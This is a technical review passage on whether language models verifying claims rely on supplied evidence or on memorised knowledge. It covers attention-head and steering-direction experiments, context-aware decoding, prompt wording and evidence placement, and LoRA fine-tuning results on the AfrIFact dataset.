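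The evidence that the same heads are involved before and after tuning is stronger. Pandere and colleagues ranked heads by how much a small change in each one's output shifted the balance between the two answers. They compared the top heads before and after tuning by dividing the number in both sets by the number in either. Two sets of ten that share nine heads have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. The overlap was 0.60 for Qwen, 0.74 for Llama and 0.82 for Gemma, whereas random sets of ten would rarely exceed 0.05. Most of these heads were in the upper half of the network, both before and after tuning. Fouilhé and colleagues also found that the two answers separate decisively only in the upper half in every model family they tested.

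To test causation, Pandere and colleagues switched off the five strongest context heads in each model. The first number in each cell below is how much the rate of following terse falsehoods fell, and the second is the rate before the intervention.

| Model | Head overlap | Drop in base model | Drop in tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.31 of 0.68 | 0.10 of 0.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.60 | 0.41 of 0.65 | 0.12 of 0.22 |
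| Gemma-3-4B | 0.82 | 0.83 of 0.87 | 0.34 of 0.37 |

The drops are smaller in the tuned models, but those models followed the text less to begin with. As a share of the original rate, the losses are similar: 95% and 92% for Gemma, 64% and 55% for Qwen, and 46% and 38% for Llama. Switching off random sets of five heads from the same layers changed the rate by no more than 0.03 on average. Switching off five memory heads had a smaller effect, raising the rate by 0.04 to 0.25, and in Llama the effect was no larger than that of some random sets.

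These results make it unlikely that tuning builds a new mechanism for settling conflicts, at least in models of this size. The connections between heads changed more. The overlap among the 50 most important connections was 0.61 for Llama, 0.54 for Gemma and 0.39 for Qwen. Pandere and colleagues decided in advance to call an overlap below 0.3 rewiring, so they class all three models as gated, with some doubt about the connections in Qwen and Gemma.

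They conclude that tuning reweights existing heads towards memory, but they have less direct evidence for the reweighting than for the survival of the heads. They gave each head a score from −1 (pure memory) to 1 (pure context):

S = (context pull − memory pull) / (|context pull| + |memory pull|)

After fine-tuning, the heads' average score changed by −0.009 in Llama, +0.003 in Qwen and −0.046 in Gemma. These changes are tiny compared with the drop of 41 to 50 points in how often the models followed the text, and Qwen's is in the wrong direction. The formula divides by the head's total pull, so a context head that became half as strong would keep the same score. Weaker heads could explain the drop, and amplifying or suppressing the heads did shift answers as expected, but these scores can't show that tuning weakened them.

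### A direction that selects the source

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for a single internal quantity that determines which answer the model gives if the heads deliver both. They built pairs of prompts with the same false statement and question but opposite instructions, "Ignore the context" and "Only listen to the context". A model passed a pair only if it answered both prompts correctly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 2,048 examples with QLoRA, which trains small matrices added to a compressed model, until it passed about nine in ten pairs.

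To find where the model registers the instruction, the researchers ran one prompt of a pair and replaced some of its attention outputs at the last token with those from the other prompt. Replacing them in layers 12 to 16 switched the source of the answer between the prompt and the model's memory. But the answer taken from the prompt had a low probability until after layer 24. The earlier layers therefore seem to carry the choice of source, and the later ones seem to fetch the answer from that source.

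Minder and colleagues then looked for that choice in the hidden state after layer 16. A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. They searched for one direction in this space, a vector u of length 1, such that exchanging only the component along u would flip the answer. If h is the last token's hidden state in one prompt and h′ its counterpart in the other, the altered state is

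h − (u·h)u + (u·h′)u

The first two terms remove the component along u, and the third adds the other prompt's component. Training adjusted u to make the other prompt's answer as likely as possible, with the model's weights fixed.

For the main test, the researchers deleted the instruction from the prompt and set the component by hand, to 6 to make the model follow the context or −6 to make it follow memory. The fine-tuned model then passed on 83% of pairs, compared with 95% when it received written instructions. The same direction worked in the instruction-tuned model without the extra fine-tuning, which passed on 73%, far more than with written instructions. It also worked in the base model when the prompt included ten examples, but without examples that model passed on none. The researchers found a corresponding direction in each of Gemma-2 9B and Mistral-7B.

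This is stronger evidence than switching off a head because the same fixed value selects the source for many different questions. It comes closer to the test that Quirke's attention head failed, which was whether a piece of internal state does the same job in a new prompt.

Changing a model's activations along a direction found by optimization may still affect the output through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Quirke cites earlier work in which an intervention on a few dimensions did this. However, Minder and colleagues found that models that were better at the task also separated the two instructions more widely along u, with a correlation of 0.908, which suggests that the models use the direction when they follow an explicit instruction. An experimenter could test whether it also governs conflicts with no instruction by measuring the component along u in such prompts and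 checking whether it predicts if the model answers from the text or from memory.

### Neurons and hidden states in claim verification

Deng and colleagues compared neuron activity in models checking claims under their two prompts, one restricting the model to a document and the other giving only the claim and asking for general knowledge. For each prompt type, they ranked the network's neurons (its individual units) by activity and kept the top ones that together made up 90% of the total. The two sets overlapped by 73.3%. The researchers interpret the shared neurons as a sign of common fact-checking behavior and the neurons specific to the claim-only prompt as a sign of memory.

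The overlap between the neurons active under the claim-only prompt and those active under the prompt with a document can't show how much a verdict depends on memory. Both prompts have the network judge a claim and return a label, so many of the same neurons would be active whether the verdict came from memory or from the document. The neurons that differ may be responding to the presence of a document or to the change of instruction. Comparing two differently worded prompts with the same document would provide a baseline for the overlap. Switching off the neurons specific to the claim-only prompt would show whether they are needed for the verdicts that stay the same when the evidence is removed.

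Their second analysis follows the hidden state as the evidence disappears. They recorded the last token's final-layer state with the full document (h₀), after r rounds of deletion (h_r) and with the claim alone (h_K), and calculated

D_r = cos(h_r − h₀, h_K − h₀)

The cosine is 1 if deleting evidence moves the state straight towards the claim-only state, and 0 if the state moves at right angles to that direction. In the model without special training, D_r rose with each round on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model reverts to its memory as the evidence runs out.

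On SciFact, the rise was from 0.427 to 0.456, a change in angle of less than two degrees. Some drift is likely even in a model that never uses its memory, because deleting most of the document makes the prompt more like one with no document. Deleting the same number of irrelevant sentences would show how much drift this causes. On ClimateFEVER, where the evidence consists of separate sentences from several sources, the states were closer to the claim-only direction throughout.

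Deng and colleagues trained a second version of the model to abstain when the evidence was missing, and it showed almost no drift after the first round. They take this as evidence that the training separates the verdict from memory. But the training also taught the model to cite nothing when it abstains, so the later prompts stay the same and the hidden state can't change.

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, studied four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using material that included claims from fact-checking sites. They told each model to write a continuation that supported a statement, then one that refuted it. They subtracted the hidden state for the false continuation from the hidden state for the true one and called the result a truth vector. Finally, they measured the angle between the truth vectors obtained with and without a text in the prompt.

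The angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply in the middle ones. Texts that contradicted the models' memory produced larger angles than texts that agreed with it, and in three of the four models the angle for contradicting texts grew again in the later layers. The contradicting texts were also longer, averaging 82 words against 51, but length doesn't fully explain the larger angles. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradicting texts turned the vector 18 to 22 degrees further than random text with the same number of words.

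Adding or subtracting the truth vector reliably changed what the models wrote. But the size of the angle didn't consistently predict how much a text changed the probabilities of "True" and "False". The prompt also told the model which side to take, so the experiment shows how the network represents true and false answers, but not how it decides between them.

### From one-word answers to three verdicts

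A context head can help the model answer "Rome" by copying the word from the prompt. It can't produce the label REFUTES this way, because the evidence doesn't contain that label. The model has to compare the evidence with the claim and turn the result into a verdict. If it relies on memory instead, it still has to compare what it remembers, such as "Paris", with the claim. The heads researchers have identified may supply the information for this comparison, but the experiments with one-word answers don't test the comparison itself.

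Minder and colleagues give a reason for caution in applying these findings to claim checking. Their models followed the prompt more successfully when it stated the answer, as in "(5+1)/2 = 7", than when it changed only one step, as in "5+1 = 8", and left the rest to be worked out. Checking a claim is more like the second case. However, Hagström and colleagues found in two small models that recasting sentence completions as claims didn't change the mechanism for choosing between text and memory. The findings therefore probably apply best to short evidence that directly states or contradicts the claim. They are less likely to hold for long documents, since Li and colleagues saw attention heads reverse their roles when the text grew from a sentence to a passage.

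None of these experiments included an equivalent of the "not enough information" (NEI) verdict. Pandere and colleagues scored heads by the difference between two answers and counted anything else as "neither". Adarsh and colleagues used only true and false. To withhold a verdict when the evidence is missing, a model has to keep a remembered answer from reaching the output without replacing it with another. None of this work shows which heads do that.

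An internal signal for whether a claim is true also doesn't necessarily indicate whether a given text supports it. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) implies this by separating factual correctness from grounding in a text. If a document says that Queen formed in Stockholm, a truth signal should favour the claim that the band formed in London, but the correct verdict is REFUTES because the document contradicts that claim.

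An experimenter could also use the Queen claim to test the heads directly. They would identify a model's context and memory heads by asking which city the band formed in, then have the model check the London claim against the Stockholm document. If the same context heads matter for verdicts, switching them off should change REFUTES to SUPPORTS. If the experimenter instead deletes the document's sentence about the band's origin, switching off the memory heads should change any remaining SUPPORTS to NEI.

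## What instructions, examples and evidence placement change without training

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which takes training data and computing time. A developer can also try to make a model use the evidence by rewording or rearranging the prompt, or by changing how a program turns the model's output into a verdict. These changes need no training, so fine-tuning is worth doing only if it works better than they do.

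### Instructions to use only the document

The five models that Jeripity Venkata tested almost always followed an instruction to answer questions using only the document. Such an instruction seems less effective in claim verification. The models that Deng and colleagues tested were also given one, but all of them kept some verdicts after the sentences they had cited were removed.

Pavlíček and colleagues used a more explicit prompt, which included the sentence "Do not fill gaps with memorized world knowledge." With this prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B gave 43 definite verdicts without the annotated evidence, 33 of which matched its verdicts with that evidence. Measuring how many other verdicts the instruction prevented would require a run without it.

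A strict instruction can also lower accuracy. One claim was that two named men who threw bacon at a mosque received eight-month jail sentences. The evidence described the attack and the sentences but didn't name the men. Qwen 3.5 9B answered SUPPORTS, the reference verdict, and called the missing names a minor gap. The 27B model answered NEI, as the prompt literally required. It answered NEI on 59 of the 105 claims labelled SUPPORTS, which explains much of its lower overall accuracy. Pavlíček and colleagues developed the prompt with the 9B model, and they note that a prompt written for the larger model might close the accuracy gap.

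### Prompt styles and worked examples

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, gave small models FEVER claims with a fixed set of sentences, some relevant and some not, and varied only the prompt's wording. One version was neutral, one asked the model to identify the evidence before choosing a label, and two stressed either supporting or refuting evidence.

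| Prompt | Qwen3-4B accuracy | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B recall, SUPPORTS | Mistral-7B recall, REFUTES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.920 | 0.598 | 0.707 | 0.108 |
| Evidence first | 0.902 | 0.610 | 0.749 | 0.102 |
| Stress on support | 0.896 | 0.614 | 0.814 | 0.060 |
| Stress on refutation | 0.910 | 0.544 | 0.377 | 0.299 |

The prompt's wording hardly changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy, but it moved Mistral-7B's verdicts towards whichever label the prompt stressed. When the prompt stressed refutation, Mistral-7B found more of the refuted claims but missed many more of the supported ones. A developer who looked only at refuted claims could mistake this for better use of the evidence. Qwen3-4B's verdicts also shifted a little when the prompt asked for the evidence first, with recall falling from 0.916 to 0.802 for REFUTES and rising from 0.922 to 0.970 for NEI.

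The bachelor's thesis *Explainable Fact-Checking with Large Language Models* (Serafeimidi, 2025) compared eight prompt styles on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B. All eight told the model to judge by the evidence alone. On 150 HOVER claims, a prompt with worked examples did best for both models, scoring 65.3% and 63.3%, but other styles did better on 350 claims about numbers.

Serafeimidi also added a sentence to the prompt stating that the claim was considered false. GPT-4o-mini then answered "False" for 47% to 73% of the numerical claims with a different correct label under most prompting styles. Some of those answers would have been "False" anyway, but the rate stayed below 30% with worked examples and with a style that splits the claim into parts. An instruction to use only the evidence therefore doesn't stop a model from following other cues in the prompt. A language model that graded the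 explanations for faithfulness to the evidence still gave them 4.3 to 4.5 out of 5 under styles that often led to the answer "False".

Worked examples also increased the use of real evidence in the tests by Hagström and colleagues that produced the DRUID dataset. They tried about 21 prompts containing zero, two or three examples to find the ones that made Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B use the text most. The best prompts had three examples, and they raised average context usage over prompts without examples in every pairing of model and dataset except one. Part of this gain may come from the prompts' wording, because the researchers selected them for high context usage.

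### More runs, more roles and larger models

Pavlíček and colleagues also compared three ways of using more computation on the same evidence. The first is to use a larger model. The second is to run the same model five times, with the passages in a different order each time, and take the majority verdict. The third is the Tribunal, the system that misread a passage about a prank website. In the Tribunal, one copy of the model, the auditor, checks the other copies' quotations without being told which verdict each one was meant to support. A program also checks that the quotations occur in the passages. If no quotation passes these checks, the Tribunal abstains.

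| Procedure | Right out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, one run | 186 | 3,754 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, one run | 156 | 3,824 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, majority of five runs | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal of 9B models | 164 | 17,244 |
| One 9B run, overruled by the Tribunal when it reaches a verdict | 195 | about 21,000 |

Five runs and the combined procedure each added about three percentage points and used roughly five times as many tokens. Those gains are small compared with the effect of passage order, which changed 8% of claims from right to wrong or from wrong to right between the single run and the majority vote.

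Requiring quotations did little to prevent unsupported verdicts. When the annotated evidence was missing, the Tribunal still reached a verdict on 38 claims, compared with 43 for a single run of the 9B model. This difference could be due to chance. With the 27B model as auditor, the number fell to 25, but the 27B model alone reached only 21. The auditor's tendency to give a verdict mattered more than dividing the task into roles. All the models ran in compressed form with their reasoning mode off, so stronger set-ups might give different results.

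### Where the evidence sits in the prompt

A model can fail to use evidence because it doesn't find it. Bernardelle and colleagues tested this by hiding the gold evidence in unrelated text, Wikipedia's article on llamas. They built prompts of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens and placed the evidence at eleven evenly spaced positions from beginning to end, for a total of 44 arrangements per model.

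The table gives accuracy on FEVEROUS, where always giving the same verdict would score 0.50. The last two columns show the lowest and highest accuracy across the four prompt lengths.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence without filler | Evidence first | Evidence halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.46–0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.52–0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.79–0.80 | 0.55–0.69 |
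| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.80–0.84 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 |

In a prompt of about 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 0.80 with the evidence at the beginning, 0.55 with it halfway through, and 0.53 with it anywhere from 60% to 90% of the way through, which is worse than it would have scored with no evidence. With the evidence halfway through a 16,384-token prompt, it scored 0.69, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Both Qwen3 models had an unexplained dip at 4,096 tokens.

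Accuracy was generally highest with the evidence at the beginning or end of the prompt, but Qwen3-32B's lowest score on FEVEROUS, 0.70, came with the evidence at the very end of a 4,096-token prompt. The model still scored above its claim-only accuracy at every position on FEVEROUS. On HOVER, it scored between 0.54 and 0.57 with the evidence 80% of the way through the prompt, compared with 0.64 from the claims alone. The HOVER scores contradict Bernardelle and colleagues' description of the model as staying above its claim-only accuracy at every position.

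When the smaller models missed the evidence, they don't seem to have relied on memory. If they had, their accuracy would have been close to what they scored from the claims alone. On ClimateFEVER, Qwen3-8B scored 0.79 from the claims alone but 0.33 with the evidence 80% of the way through a 4,096-token prompt. Always answering REFUTES would score about 0.28 on that dataset (and 0.50 on FEVEROUS), so the model was probably rejecting nearly every claim. That would be a reasonable answer to an unrelated article about llamas if the only other option is SUPPORTS.

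Moving the evidence to the beginning takes no extra work if the search step ranks it well, and cutting irrelevant passages makes the prompt cheaper and easier for the model to use. The result also affects how to judge fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model that gains accuracy on long documents may have become better at finding the relevant sentences without giving them more weight relative to its memory. Testing the original and fine-tuned models with only the evidence sentences would separate these two effects.

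### Methods that always favour the text

Context-aware decoding, which Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced, works on the scores behind the model's answer. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The method computes the logits twice, with the text and without it, and combines them:

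adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with text − α × logit without text

At α = 0 this is ordinary decoding. The larger α is, the more the method exaggerates whatever difference the text made.

Suppose a model judges the claim that Queen formed in London, and the document puts the band's origin in Stockholm. These are invented logits for the two verdicts:

| Verdict | Without text | With text | Adjusted, α = 0.5 |
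|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 × 1.0 − 0.5 × 3.0 = 0 |
| REFUTES | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0 = 0.75 |

The document lowers the probability of SUPPORTS from 95% to 62%, which isn't enough to change the verdict. After the adjustment, the verdict becomes REFUTES, at 68%. Any α above 0.2 would also change the verdict.

The calculation is the same whatever caused the scores to change. If a document about the band's musical style had lowered the model's confidence and produced the same logits, the method would also return REFUTES, although nothing in the document contradicts the claim. The method therefore increases the model's reliance on the text whether or not the text is relevant or true.

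The second computation leaves out the document, so it adds little compute when the document is long, as the formula in *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) implies. But the developer needs access to the logits.

The benefit of context-aware decoding depends on the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, altered passages to contradict a model's own answers and had it choose between its answer and the passage's. Their score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for following the text on harder questions. On one set of questions, context-aware decoding raised the score from 42.6 to 67.7 for Qwen2.5-72B but lowered it slightly for Llama-3-70B, from 38.1 to 37.0. Changing the prompt raised both scores, to 52.3 for Qwen and 53.1 for Llama.

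Wang and colleagues' own method reached 89.3 and 66.7. They fine-tune two small models, one to follow the text and one to follow memory, and add the difference between their scores, multiplied by a chosen factor, to the large model's scores. The large model's weights stay the same, but the small models need training, and the developer has to run all three. The method can also steer the large model towards memory. Either way, the developer sets the preference in advance, and the method doesn't check which source is better for a given claim.

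### Methods that choose a source for each claim

Relying more on the text helps only if the text is good. Usmanova and colleagues repeated their test of Claude Opus 4.8 on 55 climate claims. It was right about 38 with no evidence, 33 with retrieved evidence and 39 with gold evidence. Making a model rely more on retrieved text of that quality would probably make it less accurate about whether claims are true.

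The stability rule that Sun and colleagues propose alongside PAVE tries to pick the better source. The model judges a claim K times with the evidence and K times without it. Each run gives a probability p that the claim is true, and the uncertainty of a single run is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The instability of a set of runs is the entropy of their average probability minus the average of their individual entropies. It is zero when every run gives the same probability and grows as the runs disagree more. The rule subtracts the instability with evidence from the instability without it. If the result is at or below a threshold, which tuning set between −0.08 and −0.06, the rule uses the verdict made from memory. Otherwise it uses the verdict based on the evidence.

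For example, suppose four runs with evidence give 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. Their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1, and each run has an entropy of 0.47, so the instability is 0.53. If all four runs without evidence give 0.95, their instability is zero. The difference is −0.53, so the rule keeps the verdict from memory.

A stable verdict can still be wrong. If a well-written false passage leads the model to the same wrong verdict on every run, the rule will accept that verdict. A model that returns 0.5 on every run also counts as stable, although that score favors neither true nor false.

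Sun and colleagues tested the rule with K = 5, once with accurate evidence and once with false evidence. The table also shows the best of the eight alternatives they tried and each model's claim-only accuracy from their main experiment. All figures are percentages.

| Model | False evidence | Accurate evidence | Average | Best alternative | Claim only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 56.80 | 69.12 | 62.97 | 61.47 | 87.72 |
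| Llama3-8B | 59.00 | 65.20 | 62.10 | 58.05 | 61.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.38 | 67.14 | 61.26 | 61.12 | 63.51 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 51.12 | 65.01 | 58.07 | 62.22 | 60.00 |
| Phi-4 | 52.40 | 63.60 | 58.00 | 59.55 | 42.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.20 | 62.96 | 57.08 | 50.50 | 14.74 |

The rule had the highest average for four of the six models and the second highest for the other two. But the eight alternatives don't include ignoring the evidence altogether, which would give the same accuracy as showing the model only the claim, whatever the evidence. If the claims in the two experiments were similar, ignoring the evidence would have beaten the rule for Qwen3-32B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The rule would compare better if most of the evidence were accurate, as a developer would hope.

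The rule also needs ten runs for each claim instead of one, although Sun and colleagues found that K = 3, or six runs, did nearly as well. For GPT-4o-mini, a simpler method came within 0.14 points of the rule. The model is first asked whether the evidence is correct, and is shown the evidence when checking the claim only if it answers yes.

The broadest comparison is *CUB* (Hagström, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 models with seven methods, including prompts, attention-head interventions and two relatives of context-aware decoding. No method dealt well with both relevant and irrelevant text. Switching off memory heads, for instance, helped models follow conflicting text but made them easier to distract. Several methods produced nearly perfect scores on short artificial falsehoods without a comparable gain on DRUID's real claims and evidence.

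The evidence about distraction comes mainly from question answering, because only about 17 of the 4,302 DRUID test items (0.4%) had irrelevant text. One of the seven methods was fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant, irrelevant, conflicting and missing text. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way matched an unmodified 32-billion-parameter one on questions about Wikipedia passages, but this method also had the trade-off.

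## Low-rank fine-tuning on examples with evidence

In fine-tuning for claim verification, each training example is a prompt containing a claim and a text, followed by the correct verdict. Training adjusts weights to make that verdict more probable. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, so it needs far less memory than full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the original weights.

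Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way on their African-language dataset. The trained model did better on health claims when the prompt marked the relevant sentences. They concluded that it had learned to use the evidence, but their results don't show that the model relied on its memory before the training, or that it relied on it less afterwards.

### LoRA and QLoRA

A network stores its weights in matrices. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, one of them produces the queries that attention heads use to find relevant earlier tokens. It has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16,777,216 weights. LoRA freezes this matrix, W, and has the model compute with

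W + (α/r)BA

B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, so their product BA is the same size as W. Training adjusts only A and B. With r = 8, A and B together have 4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, or 0.39% of the number in W. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until the first training step. The constant α scales the contribution of BA.

The number r, called the rank, limits the change to r independent directions in the matrix's output, out of 4,096. Such a limited change may be enough to alter how much a model relies on a text, since Minder and colleagues could switch a model between using the prompt and using its memory by changing its hidden state along a single direction.

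Developers usually apply LoRA to several matrices in every layer. Anik, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *ClaimIQ at CheckThat! 2025*, applied it to the four attention matrices in each layer of Llama 3.1 8B with r = 8 and α = 16, adding about 6.8 million trainable weights to the model's 8 billion. Deng and colleagues, who test standard fine-tuning by removing the evidence, used r = 16 and α = 32. The factor α/r is 2 in both.

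Full fine-tuning needs so much memory because the computer has to keep several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. Cheung and Lam (2023), in *FactLLaMA*, give figures of 64 GB for full fine-tuning and 16 GB for LoRA. (They describe LoRA as picking out a model's most important neurons and compressing its original weights, but it does neither.)

QLoRA saves more memory by storing the frozen weights in compressed form, while A and B stay at higher precision. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up about 28 GB at the usual 16 bits per weight, 14 GB at 8 bits and 7 GB at 4 bits. The compression rounds the frozen weights, which can reduce accuracy.

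### What AfrIFact compares

The dataset has two parts. For the health part, annotators wrote 848 English claims about 93 World Health Organization articles, which average 28 sentences. For each article, they aimed to write three claims that it supports, three that it refutes and three that it doesn't settle. Translators then put the claims and articles into ten African languages, so the health scores for different languages are based on the same claims. For the culture and news part, annotators worked separately in each language and wrote about 810 claims from local Wikipedia articles and news reports.

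Azime and colleagues set aside 2,328 examples for training and 14,828 for testing. Both of their test prompts contain the whole document, and no condition gave the model the claim alone. The marked prompt also repeats the relevant sentences under their own heading, so the difference between the two prompts' scores measures only how much marking those sentences helps.

The marked prompt differs from the unmarked one in two other ways. The repeated sentences come immediately before the claim, and Bernardelle and colleagues found that a sentence's position can affect accuracy considerably. The final question also asks for a verdict based only on the evidence, rather than only on the document. A cautious model might answer NEI to this question if the marked sentences make sense only in context.

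### Results without training

The table gives each model's average accuracy, in percent, over the ten African languages, first with the unmarked prompt and then with the marked one. Each of the three verdicts covers roughly a third of the claims, so guessing would score about 33%.

| Model | Health | Culture and news |
|---|---|---|
| AfriqueQwen-14B | 33.40 → 33.74 | 35.73 → 34.98 |
| Tiny-Aya-Global | 33.24 → 34.01 | 35.14 → 37.13 |
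| Command R | 34.07 → 39.29 | 36.28 → 37.50 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.40 → 44.75 | 39.15 → 48.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 39.77 → 49.38 | 42.23 → 52.34 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 60.65 → 58.24 | 58.95 → 67.38 |
| Llama-3-70B | 51.11 → 57.85 | not reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.54 → 78.61 | 79.57 → 81.91 |

AfriqueQwen-14B, the model that Azime and colleagues later fine-tuned, is a Qwen model with extra training on African-language text. (Their table of fine-tuning results gives 34.70 for its marked culture and news score, but that row repeats the figures of another model, AfriqueGemma-12B. The 34.98 here comes from their appendix.)

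The scores near 33 probably come from models that gave nearly every claim the same verdict. Tiny-Aya-Global's unmarked scores on culture and news closely follow the share of NEI claims in each language, from about 31% in Twi to 40% in Hausa, as they would if it always answered NEI. The scoring method may have contributed. For the open models, a program usually appended each of the three labels to the prompt and took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability, so a model with a strong bias toward one label would produce it whatever the document contained.

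Marking lowered GPT-5.2's score on the health claims in all eleven languages, but since these are translations of the same claims, this is closer to one result than to eleven. The change in the question is a plausible cause. Azime and colleagues report that marking led models to give fewer mistaken SUPPORTS verdicts and more NEI verdicts on health claims. On culture and news, GPT-5.2 gained 2.3 points on average, but its accuracy rose from 69.23% to 82.00% in Zulu and fell from 91.54% to 78.00% in Twi.

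### Did the untrained models rely on memory?

Azime and colleagues describe the difference between their two conditions as small or inconsistent across many models, and take this as a sign that models often rely more on internal knowledge than on the evidence they are given. That inference would be reasonable if the unmarked prompt contained no evidence. But the prompt contains the whole document, so the difference should be small whether a model uses the text well or ignores it.

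Marking made a sizeable difference for most of the models that scored well above chance, adding between 7 and 14 points in six of the nine results for the three Gemma models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-5.2. It made little difference for AfriqueQwen-14B and Tiny-Aya-Global, but that doesn't mean they relied on memory, since a model that gives every claim the same verdict uses neither the evidence nor its memory.

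The NEI claims provide some evidence against the inference. A claim is NEI because of what its document leaves out, and a model can't learn this by recalling facts about the subject. In the health part, 281 of the 848 claims are NEI, so a model that always chose SUPPORTS or REFUTES from memory could score at most 67%. GPT-5.2 scored 82.54% with the unmarked prompt. It must have checked many of the NEI claims against their documents, unless the wording of those claims revealed their label or GPT-5.2 happened to abstain on the right ones because it didn't know the answers.

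This doesn't rule out that the models judged the other two-thirds of the claims from memory, since many are about well-known facts on common diseases. Testing the models on those claims without a document would show how many they can judge from memory. When Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8 this way, it did almost as well from the claims alone as with gold evidence. If GPT-5.2 did as well on AfrIFact's supported and refuted claims without a document as with one, its accuracy on them would show little about whether it had read the document.

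### What the training changed

Azime and colleagues put each of the 2,328 training examples into both prompt formats, making 4,656 in total, and trained AfriqueQwen-14B on them for three epochs, or passes through the data. They tried full fine-tuning, LoRA, and QLoRA at 8 and 4 bits, using a rank of 8 for LoRA and QLoRA. The table again gives averages over the African languages, first unmarked and then marked. The last row is for the model without fine-tuning, given three worked examples in the prompt, one for each verdict.

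| Version of AfriqueQwen-14B | Health | Culture and news |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.40 → 33.74 | 35.73 → 34.98 |
| LoRA | 45.95 → 56.53 | 42.55 → 43.54 |
| QLoRA, 8-bit | 47.15 → 59.99 | 49.24 → 49.71 |
| QLoRA, 4-bit | 36.30 → 45.25 | 36.04 → 38.67 |
| Full fine-tuning | 33.31 → 33.25 | 35.12 → 35.14 |
| Untrained, three examples | 68.54 → 77.25 | 60.35 → 71.24 |

On the health claims, marking the relevant sentences added almost nothing before training, but it added 10.6 points after LoRA and 12.8 after 8-bit QLoRA. These gains are too large to be due to chance, and they are the basis for the conclusion that low-rank fine-tuning teaches a model to use evidence. More precisely, the trained model was more accurate when the prompt pointed out the relevant sentences than when it had to find them in an article of about 28 sentences.

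Marking the evidence in the prompt had no comparable effect on culture and news. It raised average accuracy by 1.0 points after LoRA and 0.5 after 8-bit QLoRA, but accuracy fell in several languages. In English, it fell from 51.28% to 40.00% after LoRA. The training data contained slightly more examples from this part of the dataset than from the health part, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the difference.

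Some differences between the methods probably reflect variation between training runs. Compressing the frozen weights can't give the model new abilities, yet 8-bit QLoRA beat ordinary LoRA by 6.7 points on the unmarked culture and news prompts. Azime and colleagues did not search for the best training settings. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show which differences are real.

Full fine-tuning left the model at chance. In every language, its culture and news score was the same with both prompts and close to the share of NEI claims, so the model was almost certainly answering NEI to everything. A likely cause is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. Full fine-tuning usually needs a much lower rate than LoRA, but the researchers used similar settings for all methods. The result is therefore weak evidence that low-rank training is better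 for this task.

The benefit of marking also depended on the language. With 8-bit QLoRA, marking added 16.2 points on health claims in Swahili and 15.3 in Hausa, but only 7.2 in Wolof and 5.4 in Twi. One large collection of web text that the researchers use for comparison has 2,400 MB in Swahili, 25 MB in Twi and 5 MB in Wolof. Marking the right sentence won't help much if the model can barely process the language.

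In practice, a search program would have to choose which sentences to mark, and it would often miss the right ones. Azime and colleagues measured the share of the annotators' evidence sentences that such programs rank in their top three from a single document. The best program found 45.6% on average for health claims in the African languages, compared with 82.2% in English. The 12.8-point gain came from sentences that people had marked, so it is the most a developer could expect, and a working system would probably gain less.

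### Three worked examples beat the training

With three worked examples in the prompt, AfriqueQwen-14B without fine-tuning scored 68.54% on the unmarked health prompts and 77.25% on the marked ones, 21 and 17 points higher than the best fine-tuned version. It also did better on culture and news, where marking raised its score by 10.9 points but barely raised the scores of the fine-tuned versions.

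Three examples can't teach a model Hausa or medicine, so the model must already have been able to read the documents and compare them with the claims. The examples probably just showed it how to answer. Its score of 33% without them is therefore a poor baseline for measuring what the training taught. Compared with prompting with three examples, fine-tuning increased the gain from marking from 8.7 to 12.8 points on health claims, reduced it from 10.9 to 0.5 on culture and news, and lowered accuracy throughout.

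Models that already handled the task gained less from examples, or gained nothing. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the unmarked health prompts fell from 82.54% to 80.54% when the prompt included three examples, and Gemma-3-27B's fell from 60.65% to 56.37%.

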